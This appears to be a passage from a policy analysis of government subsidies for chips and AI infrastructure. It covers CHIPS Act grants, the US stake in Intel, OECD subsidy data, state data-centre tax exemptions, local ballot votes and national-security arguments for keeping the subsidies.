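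Research funding was much less secure. Commerce had awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a national chip research centre. In August 2025 the department cancelled the award, saying Natcast's creation had broken federal law, and Natcast laid off its staff the next month. By GAO's count, Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards in all and had spent only about $507 million of the $11 billion. A new administration can evidently end a large AI-related subsidy quickly, at least when the recipient is a young non-profit rather than a company with half-built factories.

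Commerce has since begun to spend the research money on individual companies. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent worth $874 million with seven firms working on chips, memory and packaging for large computers (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, 2026). Letters of intent come before final awards, so none of that money had been paid at that point. In October Commerce made final awards of up to $389 million to four firms, mostly for power semiconductors (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026).

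It isn't possible to say exactly how much of this is support for AI. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 59% of the factory grants awarded by January 2025 were for the most advanced logic chips and 20% for the most advanced memory. AI systems need both, but so do phones and laptops, and the same factory can supply all of them. Some of the latest awards are less directly connected to AI. The largest of these went to USA Rare Earth for mining, metals and magnets.

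### Grants in exchange for shares

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. Fortune (2025) reported that the government bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was $24.80. It paid with $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out.

This deal turned most of the subsidy into an ordinary purchase. Including about $2.2 billion in earlier grants, Intel received $11.1 billion, and the shares it gave up were worth $10.7 billion at the market price. The remaining gift was therefore less than half a billion dollars, not counting tax credits. In return for the shares, Commerce also dropped Intel's unfinished milestones. It now treats all six Intel projects as complete because the company has spent an amount equal to its factory award, and Intel no longer has to report on the original milestones. The government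 thereby gave up its main means of making sure that Intel built what it had promised.

About $3.2 billion of the $8.9 billion is for Secure Enclave, a programme meant to secure a supply of advanced chips for the military. This money is closer to procurement than the rest because the government wants the chips for itself. But it funds the supplier's capacity, which a customer paying the ordinary price would not do.

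Intel may have had little choice. Court documents indicate that the US Commerce Department told the company the deal was not a negotiation, according to *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026). Intel's lawyers dispute the account of the shareholder who is suing, and a judge will hear the case on 10 December.

The value of the government's stake in Intel has swung widely since. It was about $36 billion in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). It reached $61 billion at the share price's peak in June and fell to $24 billion by early November, according to Phillips's *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (2026). These swings don't change the size of the subsidy, which depends on the terms on which the government bought the shares. But the treasury now loses money if Intel does badly,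 which gives it a new reason to help the company again.

Commerce now often requires companies to give it shares in return for awards. USA Rare Earth gave the government equity valued at $277 million for a grant of the same amount, and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) valued at about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. According to NIST, the seven firms with letters of intent must also give up a minority stake. If those valuations are fair, each dollar Commerce announces now contains less subsidy than it did in the 2024 grants. The awards may still help companies that could not have found a private investor on the same terms.

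State shareholding in China has a longer history and works differently. The government set up its Integrated Circuit Fund in 2014 to invest $23 billion in chipmakers, and state-owned companies and local governments also buy stakes, according to TechNode (2019). The state owned 95% of the equity in Shanghai Huali, a chip factory.

State equity is a subsidy when the government accepts a lower return than private investors would. Suppose private investors would want 12% a year to put $10 billion into a risky chip factory, and a state fund accepts 3% (these figures are invented). The company saves $900 million a year, even though the government has made an investment and not a grant. An OECD study of 21 large chip companies included this kind of support and found that governments had given them more than $50 billion in all forms of support between 2014 and 2018. Chinese firms received 86% of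 the equity that was provided on terms favouring the company. With Intel the terms favoured the state, so the Chinese and US governments' shareholdings are not the same kind of subsidy, even though both count as state equity.

### Chip support in other countries

The published figures for different governments measure very different things, as the table shows.

| Government | Sum | What the sum measures |
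|---|---|---|
| United States | $31.7 billion | Factory grants awarded by July 2026 |
| United States | $13.1 billion | Factory grants paid by April 2026 |
| China | About $47.5 billion | Size of the third national chip fund at its launch in May 2024 |
| European Union | €43 billion | Public and private money that the European Commission hoped to raise through its 2023 Chips Act |
| Japan | ¥330 billion | Public money for one new chipmaker, Rapidus, by 2023 |
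| South Korea | $55 billion | Support for the chip industry, 2014 to 2023 |
| Taiwan | $16 billion | Support for the chip industry, 2014 to 2023 |

The European total overstates new public spending because it includes investment the Commission hoped private companies would make, and €11 billion that was to come from money already in other funds. Japan's strategy offers tax breaks and subsidies to companies that invest in chips or data centres, but the OECD notes that the government put no precise cost on them.

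Tom's Hardware describes a comparison of several countries' spending from 2014 to 2023. China spent the most, 3.6 times as much as the United States, followed by South Korea with $55 billion, the EU with $47 billion and Japan with $17.5 billion. The order may have changed since, because the totals end before most of the CHIPS Act payments and before China's third fund.

### Subsidies as a share of company revenue

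The OECD avoids relying on announcements by measuring the subsidies companies have received. Its MAGIC database covers large manufacturers in 15 industries. In June, the OECD (2026) reported that these companies received $108 billion in subsidies in 2024, or 1.3% of their revenue, the second-highest share on record.

Chips are among the most heavily subsidised of the 15 industries. Between 2005 and 2024, chipmakers worldwide received subsidies worth just over 2% of their revenue on average, but those based in China received nearly 10% in 2021 and 2022. According to an OECD policy brief, the industry-wide share has risen considerably since at least 2020, and it varies a great deal between companies.

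In 2024 the chip industry's sales rose by 30%. Its subsidies fell slightly as a share of revenue, so they must have grown by nearly 30%. A government that had promised to hold chip support steady as a share of revenue could have raised its spending by 30% that year without breaking the promise.

The OECD counts grants, corporate tax concessions and loans at below-market rates. It doesn't yet count shares that governments buy on favourable terms, though it plans to add them. That omission matters more for chips than for steel or cement, because technology companies rely less on borrowing and more on selling shares. The 10% figure therefore leaves out China's chip funds and probably understates Chinese support. Intel's deal is hard to measure for a different reason, which is that the government swapped grants for shares. A count without equity would either include the whole payment as a grant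 or leave it out, and neither would show the small subsidy that remained.

The OECD database groups companies mainly by headquarters location, so American money for TSMC's factory in Arizona counts as support for a Taiwanese company. It records money received, so it leaves out awards that the US Commerce Department has not yet paid. The evidence on China is getting worse because many companies that used to list their grants individually now publish only a total.

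*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, by Thurk, Pinelopi Goldberg and others, finds that Chinese chip subsidies are large but not out of line with those of other countries once the size of China's market is taken into account. This is compatible with the OECD's finding. Chinese companies supply only 4.5% of the world's chips, according to Tom's Hardware, but China buys a great many, so the same subsidy looks enormous relative to the companies' revenue and ordinary relative to the market they sell to.

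Zhu and Guo, economists at the Chinese think tank CF40 Institute, raise a separate objection in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They use the annual reports of more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies to challenge the idea that subsidies and state bank loans explain why Chinese firms compete so well. Their objection concerns what the subsidies achieved, so a promise to cut subsidies would still cover them.

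### Data centres and the cost of using AI

The main federal help for American data centres is bonus depreciation, a form of accelerated depreciation that lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. In *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators*, the AI Now Institute calls on Congress to end bonus depreciation for data-centre equipment and to bar data centres from state and local tax exemptions.

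Bonus depreciation is worth less than the tax it saves up front, because the company would have deducted the cost eventually. A company that buys $10 billion of servers and pays tax at 21% saves $2.1 billion in tax either way. With bonus depreciation it gets the whole saving at once, while spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save it $420 million a year. If the company can borrow at 7%, getting the money early is worth about $260 million, or 2.6% of the price of the servers. The benefit is probably lower still, since the ordinary tax rules already allow larger deductions in the early years.

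Bonus depreciation also covers most other business equipment, from tractors to machine tools. Under a strict definition, it is not a subsidy to AI, because the government didn't choose who benefits. To include it in a promise on AI, signatories would have to exclude servers from the general rule, as AI Now proposes.

Governments can also support data centres without paying them anything. If a state sells a site for $10 million that a private buyer would have bought for $50 million, it has given the developer $40 million, but its accounts show only income from a sale. Cheap electricity can be just as hard to see, for example when a data centre pays the average rate while other customers pay for the new power station built to supply it. The OECD's *Industrial subsidies* lists subsidised energy among the ways companies receive support and says it is especially common in heavy industry. Large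 data centres now use power on a similar scale, so governments may well extend the practice to them.

Deployment subsidies give public money to users, although most of it soon reaches suppliers. Beijing's computing subsidies are worth 100 million RMB (about $14 million) a year, a tiny amount compared with the country's chip funds. Through the IndiaAI Mission, India's government offers start-ups and researchers chip time below its market cost. Both programmes make computing cheaper for users and bring customers to the owners of the chips.

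A state that paid for chatbot subscriptions would send the money to the developer even more directly. A million subscriptions at $20 a month would cost $240 million a year. In most countries that money would go abroad, since few have a leading AI developer of their own. The foreign developer would still want the scheme to continue, but it could point to fewer local jobs than a chipmaker with a factory in the country.

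Some awards don't fit neatly into either category. The US Commerce Department gave the AI company SandboxAQ $500 million, in exchange for equity, to use AI to find new materials for making chips. The award funds both chip research and a large amount of AI use.

### Public money beside private money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. At that rate, they would spend as much in a week as the US Commerce Department had paid to chip factories by April 2026. Not all of the companies' spending is for AI or in the United States, and Amazon's share includes warehouses.

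The comparison is a little unfair, because the four companies mostly buy chips and build data centres, while the grants go to chip factories. Comparing each subsidy with the investment it supports is more useful. Samsung could recover up to 48% of the cost of its Texas factories. A data-centre company might save 2.6% on its servers through bonus depreciation, and another 6% in a state that waives a 6% sales tax. Together that is less than 9% of the cost of the equipment, and a smaller share of the cost of the whole project, since the building gets neither benefit in this example.

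If all $740 billion went on American servers, bonus depreciation would be worth 2.6% of that spending, or $19 billion, more than Commerce had paid out in four years of the factory programme. The true figure must be well below that, but the estimate suggests that tax relief could cost the government more than the chip grants that get most of the attention, while doing much less to change what companies build.

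### What would companies build without subsidies?

Subsidies for chip factories mainly influence where companies build. The American share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, as Taiwan and South Korea attracted many of the new factories. If the United States alone ended its support, some projects would probably move back to Asia, and the world's chip supply might not change much.

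Delays are the best evidence that subsidies matter. TSMC postponed its second Arizona factory by at least a year and cited uncertainty about its grant as one reason. GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for Congress to pass the CHIPS Act before submitting construction plans for a new factory in New York state. But companies negotiating for money have a motive to blame delays on the lack of it, and TSMC also had trouble finding skilled workers for its first Arizona factory.

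A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that American chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies in June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the CHIPS and Science Act. This suggests they expected the money to make new factories worthwhile, but they may have been expanding anyway because of a worldwide chip shortage, which was at its worst that year.

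TSMC's later decision to invest more suggests the opposite, because its grant did not increase. But the extra spending could still qualify for the tax credit, and President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. The Commerce Department does not always consider whether a company needs its help. Among the selection criteria that GAO lists for recent awards, only those for materials and equipment projects include whether a project needs the subsidy to be viable in the United States.

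If every government cut its chip subsidies at once, no country would lose factories to a rival's grants, as it might if it acted alone. Companies would build where costs were lowest, which would probably favour Taiwan and South Korea because they already have the suppliers and skilled workers. The world might also end up with fewer or more expensive chips. Thurk and co-authors conclude that government support was vital to the industry's growth. They also estimate that chipmakers' costs fall with experience and that much of this learning spreads to companies in other countries. If so, a subsidy in one country makes chips cheaper elsewhere, and ending all of them would cause a loss that no single government would notice.

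Data centres depend much less on public money. Demand for AI computing often exceeds supply, as Jackson and Hogg observe, and a tax break for chip buyers doesn't produce more chips in the short run. It mostly raises what buyers can offer for existing chips, much as a petrol subsidy does in a shortage, so part of the benefit goes to the companies that sell the chips.

Even without a shortage, the effect would be modest. If a data-centre company lost a saving worth 9% of its costs and built 9% less as a result, 91% of the construction would still go ahead. The 9% cut in construction is a guess, but companies would have to be several times more sensitive to cost for subsidies to explain most of the boom. A single state's tax exemption can have a much larger effect on where a data centre is built, because the company can build in a neighbouring state instead.

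Subsidies probably matter more where private companies have little reason to build. A university that relies on publicly funded chips may have no other way to get them, and a small country may attract no large data centre without offering cheap land or power. Ending that support would take computing away from researchers and smaller countries but have little effect on the companies that do most of the spending.

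## Do voters defend AI subsidies as they defend cheap fuel?

American voters have so far not defended AI subsidies the way voters defend cheap fuel. The best test is the sales tax exemption that many US states give data centres, because it is expensive and the fight over it has been public. Voters have tried to stop data centres, and the tax breaks have few defenders outside business groups, building unions and state governments, but most of the exemptions have survived.

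About three dozen states waive sales tax on data-centre equipment for companies that promise enough investment or jobs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*. The waiver usually covers servers, cooling systems and generators, and often lasts ten years or more.

### How the cost outgrew the forecasts

The cost of an uncapped exemption grows with companies' purchases, and Ohio's grew far faster than its officials expected. Based on past years, they forecast that it would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion (Fortune, 2026). At Ohio's 5.75% tax rate, exempt purchases were about $28 billion, compared with the roughly $2.4 billion implied by the forecast.

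The exemption cost $555 million in 2024, according to the newsroom Signal Ohio. The combined cost for the two years is 5.75% of about $37 billion, which is also the amount of data-centre investment that Governor Mike DeWine credits to those years. Somebody may have calculated one figure from the other, but either way the exemption's cost grew because construction did.

Other states made similar mistakes. The table compares what each state expected, or paid in an earlier year, with a more recent figure.

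| State | Forecast or earlier cost | More recent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million a year (early forecasts) | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | $130 million (forecast) | Over $1 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Ohio | $136 million (forecast) | Nearly $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Georgia | $10 million in 2020 | $625 million a year (state audit) |
| Illinois | $10 million at the start | $370 million four years later |

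Texas lost between $5 million and $30 million a year on its data center tax break from 2014 to 2022, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). The state now expects to lose $3.2 billion over the next two years. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* gives a much higher figure for Georgia, $2.5 billion in 2026. That figure includes local sales taxes, but they would at most roughly double the state's loss, so the newer estimate must also assume far more construction.

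Exempting a data centre's equipment from tax keeps costing the state money after the centre opens, because some AI equipment lasts only about three years. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites a Tax Foundation estimate that a $5 billion data centre could easily spend over $1 billion a year on equipment. Exempting those purchases would cost Ohio at least $57 million a year. Amazon's agreement with Ohio, signed in 2014, can last until 2055. Officials first put its cost at $77 million, but Zach Schiller of Policy Matters Ohio, a group that opposes the exemption, told Bloomberg Tax that it could reach 20 times that.

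A cap prevents costs from growing as they did in Pennsylvania. The state began in 2016 with a data center tax refund limited to $5 million a year, and lawmakers replaced it in 2021 with an uncapped exemption (Spotlight PA, 2026). The exemption cost $41.1 million in 2024–25 and then $114.8 million, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026).

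### Are the exemptions subsidies?

Walczak argues in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* that these exemptions are normal tax treatment and cost the states nothing. Walczak wrote the paper for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes.

The argument starts from the purpose of a sales tax, which is to tax the final consumer once. If a state taxes the miller's machines, the baker's oven and then the loaf, the price of bread includes three taxes. Economists call this "pyramiding", and 41 of the 45 states with a sales tax automatically exempt manufacturing machinery to limit it. Walczak says a server is production equipment, just as a machine tool is. But only New York and West Virginia automatically exempt equipment for all data centres, and most other states make operators qualify. On this view, data centres are treated slightly worse than factories.

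Walczak attributes the confusion to how the exemptions developed. States wrote them for machines that make physical goods, so servers did not qualify. In the late 2000s Virginia was losing data centres to North Carolina and other states, so it created an exemption for them and presented it as an incentive. Other states copied it. Walczak notes that nobody opposes Texas's exemption for manufacturers, which now costs $11.5 billion a year, several times as much as the state's exemption for data centres.

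Critics reply that states often don't tax data-centre services either, so they may collect no tax at any stage. Walczak answers that businesses buy most of these services and pass the cost on in goods that states do tax. Free services paid for by advertising make up only about 15% of the output. His answer is reasonable, and it also applies to factories that sell to other companies.

Most states choose which companies get the sales tax exemption. In Texas, a company with its own 100,000-square-foot building can qualify if it invests $200 million, but a company that rents space in a shared data centre cannot. In Ohio, a board decides case by case. It gave Amazon a full exemption that could last 41 years and gave Crusoe, a smaller company, a 50% exemption for ten years. Two companies can therefore buy identical servers and pay different tax. The difference is a subsidy to the favoured company,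 even if an ideal sales tax would exempt both.

Walczak's argument would hold if a state exempted all business equipment on the same terms. The exemption would then resemble federal bonus depreciation, which most businesses can also claim. A state could therefore get around a promise to cut AI subsidies by extending its exemption to all businesses, while giving up at least as much revenue as before.

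Walczak also says that Ohio lost no revenue when data centres grew faster than expected. That is true only for data centres that would not have come without the exemption. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026) reports that a Georgia state audit found about 70% of construction there would have happened anyway. If the same share of exempt purchases would have happened without the exemption, Georgia gave up about $440 million of the $625 million. The official cost estimates are too high, but Walczak's estimate of zero is much further from the truth.

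### What the industry offers in return

According to the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation, ending Ohio's sales-tax exemption would cut data-centre investment and jobs by about a third. The state would have about $500 million less revenue overall, because it would lose more in other taxes from projects that no longer went ahead than it gained in sales tax.

The Chamber and Georgia's auditors both expect about two thirds of construction to go ahead without the tax break, but they disagree about what the remaining third is worth. The Chamber's report came out before Ohio discovered that its exemption cost nearly $1.6 billion. If the report relied on the state's old forecast, it greatly underestimated what the state would recover.

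Data centres employ few people once they open. Bloomberg Tax found that Ohio's 19 active agreements were worth about $549 million when the state signed them, and that the companies promised 496 jobs. That is about $1.1 million a job, and the real cost is probably higher because the early estimates were too low. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, says the job count leaves out the electricians and plumbers who regularly service the buildings. Construction employs many more people. In Georgia, a union leader who defends the exemption says data centre work takes up about half the working time of 22,000 construction workers.

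Data centres can bring a county very large tax revenue. They supply almost 45% of the revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia, from 3% of its land. New Albany, Ohio, collected $10 million from them last year and spent some of it on a larger police station and a playground. Because the state gives up most of the sales tax while the county collects the property tax, a data centre can be worthwhile for the county but not for the state.

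Independent studies find smaller gains than the industry suggests. A Georgia Tech study that Hong describes found that employment rose about 3.5% and wages 5% after a data centre opened. Electricity prices also rose about 5%. Brookings, a think tank, found no effect on wages. It also suggested that subsidies may matter most for the data centres that create the fewest jobs.

Sales tax can be significant for companies. Walczak cites a model of a $1 billion data centre that earns $33 million a year. The tax would take $58.3 million in the first year, almost two years' profit, and an average of $9.7 million a year after that. But the model assumes a return of only 3.3% on the investment, and the tax would take a much smaller share of a more profitable data centre's earnings.

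### How Americans voted

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed them and defeated 13 that would have helped data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments. Voters sided against data centres in all 21 Ohio contests.

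Opposition to data centres extends beyond the towns that voted. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new ones (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, links the ballot results to worries about electricity costs and local control.

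The best evidence that electricity bills matter comes from Georgia. In 2025, when the effect of data centres on bills became a major issue, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates the state's utilities. They won a third this November and took control for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Ruddock adds that AI-industry campaign groups spent millions on the midterms with little result, but that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

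Only one of the 41 local contests, in Perry, Ohio, concerned tax incentives. It required developers who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees. In the others, voters were deciding whether a data centre could open nearby, and a town can ban data centres while the state continues to exempt every server installed elsewhere from tax.

The exemption may cost households more than the rise in electricity prices does. Ohio has about 12 million people, so its $1.6 billion exemption comes to roughly $130 a person a year. For a household that pays $150 a month for electricity, a 5% increase adds $90 a year. Even if a third of the data centres would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, an average household would lose more through it than through higher prices, but that loss doesn't appear on a bill.

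Anger about data centres can still turn into opposition to their tax break. Matt Brass, a Republican state senator in Georgia, voted to create the exemption in 2018. After residents near Brass's home organised against a proposed $17 billion data centre, Brass led the effort to end the exemption for new projects, and told Bloomberg Government that the opposition "probably flipped me 100% on the issue".

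### What the states did

The CBPP found that only Maine repealed all of its data-centre subsidies. In the largest markets, lawmakers mostly stopped new exemptions or left the law unchanged.

Arizona's budget, which Governor Katie Hobbs signed on 13 June, bars the state for three years from granting new exemptions. Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, reports that the freeze lasts through 2029 and followed public opposition to proposed projects.

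Ohio has suspended its sales-tax exemption for data centres, but only for new applicants, though some accounts say it repealed the exemption. In 2025 the legislature voted to end it for future data centres, but Governor DeWine vetoed that part of the budget. In May 2026, a week after Signal Ohio revealed the exemption's real cost, DeWine told the board that approves exemptions to stop considering new ones while a legislative committee studied the industry. Existing exemptions continue, and were worth about $2 billion last year, including local taxes (Stein, 2026, *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment*).

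The legislature has not settled the matter since. *Tax dispute derails Ohio effort to regulate data centers* (Tomich, 2026) reports that a disagreement over the tax break blocked a wider bill to regulate data centres in June. In August, DeWine left the decision to the next governor. A Senate bill to end new exemptions got its first hearing after the November votes, but *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (Focal News, 2026) describes it as unlikely to pass. Lawmakers also have until the end of this month to override the 2025 veto.

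Pennsylvania came closest to repealing its data centre tax exemption without doing so. In 2026, 197 of 202 House members and 44 of 50 senators voted for bills that included repeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Party leaders then failed to agree on it, and the July budget left the exemption in place (Huangpu, 2026, *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched*). The budget only required larger data centres to disclose their energy and water use. Repeal was still only a possibility on 2 November, when *What to know about Pennsylvania's data center tax exemption* (Liber, Ramm and colleagues, 2026) described residents, officials, unions and companies as having conflicting interests.

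Georgia's Senate passed Brass's repeal bill in March. Senators wanted to use the recovered money for income tax cuts, while House members wanted a property tax cap. Governor Brian Kemp had vetoed an earlier repeal in 2024. According to Walczak, the exemption still runs to the end of 2031. Illinois also kept its exemption, which can last up to 20 years.

Virginia kept its exemption, which runs to 2035, and added a new tax. The state Senate wanted to repeal the exemption and the House wanted to keep it, which delayed the budget. In June they compromised on a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour used by data centres, up to $600 million a year (Andrews, 2026, *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax*). Governor Abigail Spanberger said the tax would make the industry pay "its fair share" (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers*).

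The new tax recovers at most three eighths of the $1.6 billion that the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. The tax has a cap, which the exemption lacks, so if data centres bought twice as much equipment, the exemption would cost $3.2 billion and the tax would recover less than a fifth of that. Senators have promised to keep trying to repeal the exemption.

Washington State has cut a larger share of its data centre subsidy than Arizona or Ohio. Its legislature ended the tax break on replacement servers, which the governor's office expects will raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now proposes to end the remaining exemption for new data centres, which would raise a little over $25 million. Arizona and Ohio have stopped only new exemptions, so companies that already have one can still replace their servers tax-free. In Washington, replacement servers accounted for most of the lost tax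 revenue.

Texas may act next. Its legislature meets in January, and Joan Huffman, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, has called the exemption's cost "unsustainable" and may file a bill to repeal it.

### Cheap petrol and untaxed servers

Data-centre exemptions lack most of what makes cheap petrol popular.

| | Cheap petrol | Data-centre exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Drivers see the price beside the road and pay it regularly | The tax break is invisible, but the building and its power lines are not |
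| Who gains | Drivers, especially richer ones, and bus passengers | Data-centre companies, building workers and counties that collect property tax |
| Who pays | The treasury or the state oil company | State and local treasuries |
| How widely the gain spreads | Millions of households in the country that pays | A few large companies, with any saving for users spread around the world |

Ending an exemption, unlike ending a petrol subsidy, doesn't directly raise household bills, and the state can use the revenue for something visible. In Ohio, the vetoed repeal would have helped pay for lower income taxes on people earning over $100,000. An Indiana bill that did not advance would have used the money to exempt household utility bills from sales tax.

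The budget pressure is different too. A state that exempts servers lacks the extra income an oil exporter has to cover the growing cost, although new property and income tax revenue offsets some of it. Legislators who need money therefore have a reason to review the exemption even without pressure from voters.

Even so, exemptions have outlasted the anger because influential people defend them. Governors in Ohio and Georgia vetoed repeal. Business groups and building unions warned Ohio that companies would go to other states. Companies also hold long agreements, and Walczak and the Georgia union leader argue that a state would break its promises by ending them early. Tax breaks for oil drilling survive similarly, but far fewer people know about them. If construction slowed and the protests faded, the data-centre exemptions could become just as obscure and remain law.

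### Would people defend cheaper AI?

A deployment subsidy would have more in common with cheap petrol. Suppose a government paid $15 of a $20 monthly AI subscription for 10 million people, at a cost of $1.8 billion a year. If the subsidy ended, each subscriber's monthly charge would rise from $5 to $20. The $15 increase is close to the $25 a month that a driver would lose in the earlier petrol example.

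There is little direct evidence on whether people would object to losing AI subsidies. Beijing's computing subsidies go to companies, and India's cheap chip time goes to start-ups and researchers, so neither scheme shows how households would react. The votes on data centres don't settle the question either, because somebody can oppose a data centre near their home and still want cheap access to the services that run in it.

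The industry has already tried to win over consumers. Walczak argues that taxing servers would raise the price of groceries, streaming and email, because companies use data centres at every step of their work. Shoppers have not visibly rallied behind the exemptions, but the saving is too small for that to prove much. If servers made up half the cost of a $20 subscription, a 5.75% sales tax would add less than 60 cents. People might still fight for a larger saving, such as $15 a month that they can see on a bill.

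Voters would probably defend AI subsidies less strongly than motorists defend cheap fuel. Someone who loses a subsidised subscription can switch to a free or cheaper AI service, but a commuter with no bus service can't easily stop driving. For now, higher subscription prices would also raise other prices less than higher fuel prices do. The strongest defenders would probably be freelancers and small firms that had built their work around the subsidised service, as taxi and lorry drivers have around cheap diesel.

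The risk would also depend on the subsidy's design. A fixed payment per person has a predictable maximum cost, but a promise to hold the price of AI use at a set level would cost more as people used more, as a frozen pump price does. That promise would be the riskiest kind, because its cost and the number of people defending it would grow together.

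## Will national-security arguments keep AI subsidies in place?

Officials who want to keep an unpopular subsidy can call it a matter of national security. This argument is stronger for chips than it was for fuel, because a government that stops paying may lose factories to a rival that keeps subsidising them. The argument will probably keep public money flowing to chipmakers, but it hasn't stopped particular programmes from ending, and it hardly applies to state tax breaks for data centres.

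### The reasons governments give

The American chip programme rests on a defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021. According to GAO, the law requires the Commerce Department to give priority to factories that fill gaps in the domestic supply chain and provide a secure supply of chips for defence, critical infrastructure and technological leadership. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress also wanted American factories to make the chips used in American weapons. Officials have since linked the programme to AI as well. NIST quotes a Commerce official who expects the latest research money to help American industry expand its AI workloads "securely and rapidly".

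Bown and Wang (2024) attribute the worry about chips to the growth of China's industry and the concentration of production in other parts of East Asia. Taiwan matters most. A survey of companies that design chips but don't make them found that Taiwanese factories produced 56% of their wafers (the silicon discs cut into chips) between 2004 and 2019, while American factories produced 7%.

Governments can also want control over the AI that their citizens and ministries use. If a country rents all its computing from abroad, a foreign government can cut it off. This concern can justify public money for computing even in countries with no chip industry and no military rival.

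Still, most governments have not justified their chip subsidies mainly on security grounds. Thurk, Pinelopi Goldberg, Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Giulia Lo Forte labelled the stated goals of 58 chip policies from 2010 to 2022, each of which could have several. Economic growth appeared in 38 of them, international competitiveness in 23, resilience in 10 and national security in six. Security first appeared in 2018, in the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada. The count gives a $39 billion act the same weight as a small research grant, and it ends before the AI boom. It may also understate concern about security, because "resilience" includes self-sufficiency, which China and India already wanted in the early 2010s. Even so, at least 42 of the 58 policies had neither resilience nor national security as a stated goal.

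### Testing the argument

The full argument for keeping the subsidies has five steps:

1. Advanced chips and AI affect a country's military and economic strength.
2. The country could lose access to them.
3. Left alone, companies would not build enough capacity in safe places.
4. Subsidies get that capacity built.
5. Rivals will keep paying, so a country that stops alone will fall behind.

Chips and AI matter to armed forces, but military need accounts for only a small part of the subsidies. Congress reserved $3.5 billion of the $39 billion in factory funding, or 9%, for Secure Enclave, the programme that supplies the military and intelligence agencies. The real share is higher because other subsidised factories also sell to military contractors. Even so, a promise to restrain subsidies could exempt military supply and still cover most chip support.

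The wider idea of "supply-chain security" is much harder to limit. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, Commerce awarded $765 million in new factory grants, according to GAO. About 70% went to three companies that mine or refine metals or make magnets. Chip factories need some of these materials, but so do many other industries, and officials could justify subsidizing almost any input in the same way. The G20 had the same problem with the word "inefficient" in its pledge on fossil fuel subsidies.

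Countries do risk losing access to chips, but a cut-off would work differently from an oil embargo. Once a country has burned its oil stocks, its lorries stop. If it lost its supply of Taiwanese chips, carmakers and others that build chips into their products would suffer quickly, but existing data centres would keep running. The country could no longer expand its AI computing, and would gradually lose the ability to replace equipment, some of which lasts only about three years. A new chip factory takes years to build, so a government can't wait for a crisis before it acts. The case for paying in advance is therefore stronger for chips than for fuel, for which emergency stocks already exist.

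Companies would also plausibly build too little in safe places. A chipmaker that chooses the cheapest site saves money, while the whole economy bears the risk that a war closes the factory. This reasoning does not hold for American data centres, because companies are already spending enormous sums to build them at home.

It is more doubtful whether subsidies can make a country independent of foreign technology. Thurk and co-authors found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier despite using much the same policies as other Asian countries, which were American allies and had better access to that technology. Similarly, a government that fills a subsidised data centre with imported chips gains physical control of those chips but still depends on a foreign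 supplier for the next generation.

### Why rivalry makes chips different from fuel

The country in the earlier example, which spent $5 billion a year on cheap petrol, would save that money by ending the subsidy, whatever its neighbours did. Its drivers would be worse off, and its manufacturers might complain that foreign competitors had cheaper energy. But its neighbours' cheap petrol would not make the reform a mistake.

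Chip subsidies are different because what one government gains depends on what the others do. If the United States stopped paying and China didn't, some factories would move, and the skills would move with them. The United States could not quickly regain those skills with the money it saved, because chipmakers improve and lower their costs by making chips. Both governments might prefer that both stopped, but still keep paying for fear of being the only one to stop.

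Customers can also switch suppliers quickly. The estimates by Thurk and co-authors imply that if a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, cuts its price by 5% relative to an equivalent foreign one, its relative sales more than double. Limited capacity and long contracts would slow the switch, but a fairly small subsidy could still shift many orders.

Governments ended most of their 2022 fuel subsidy schemes once prices fell, but there is no similar price or date at which a finance minister could conclude that competition with China is over.

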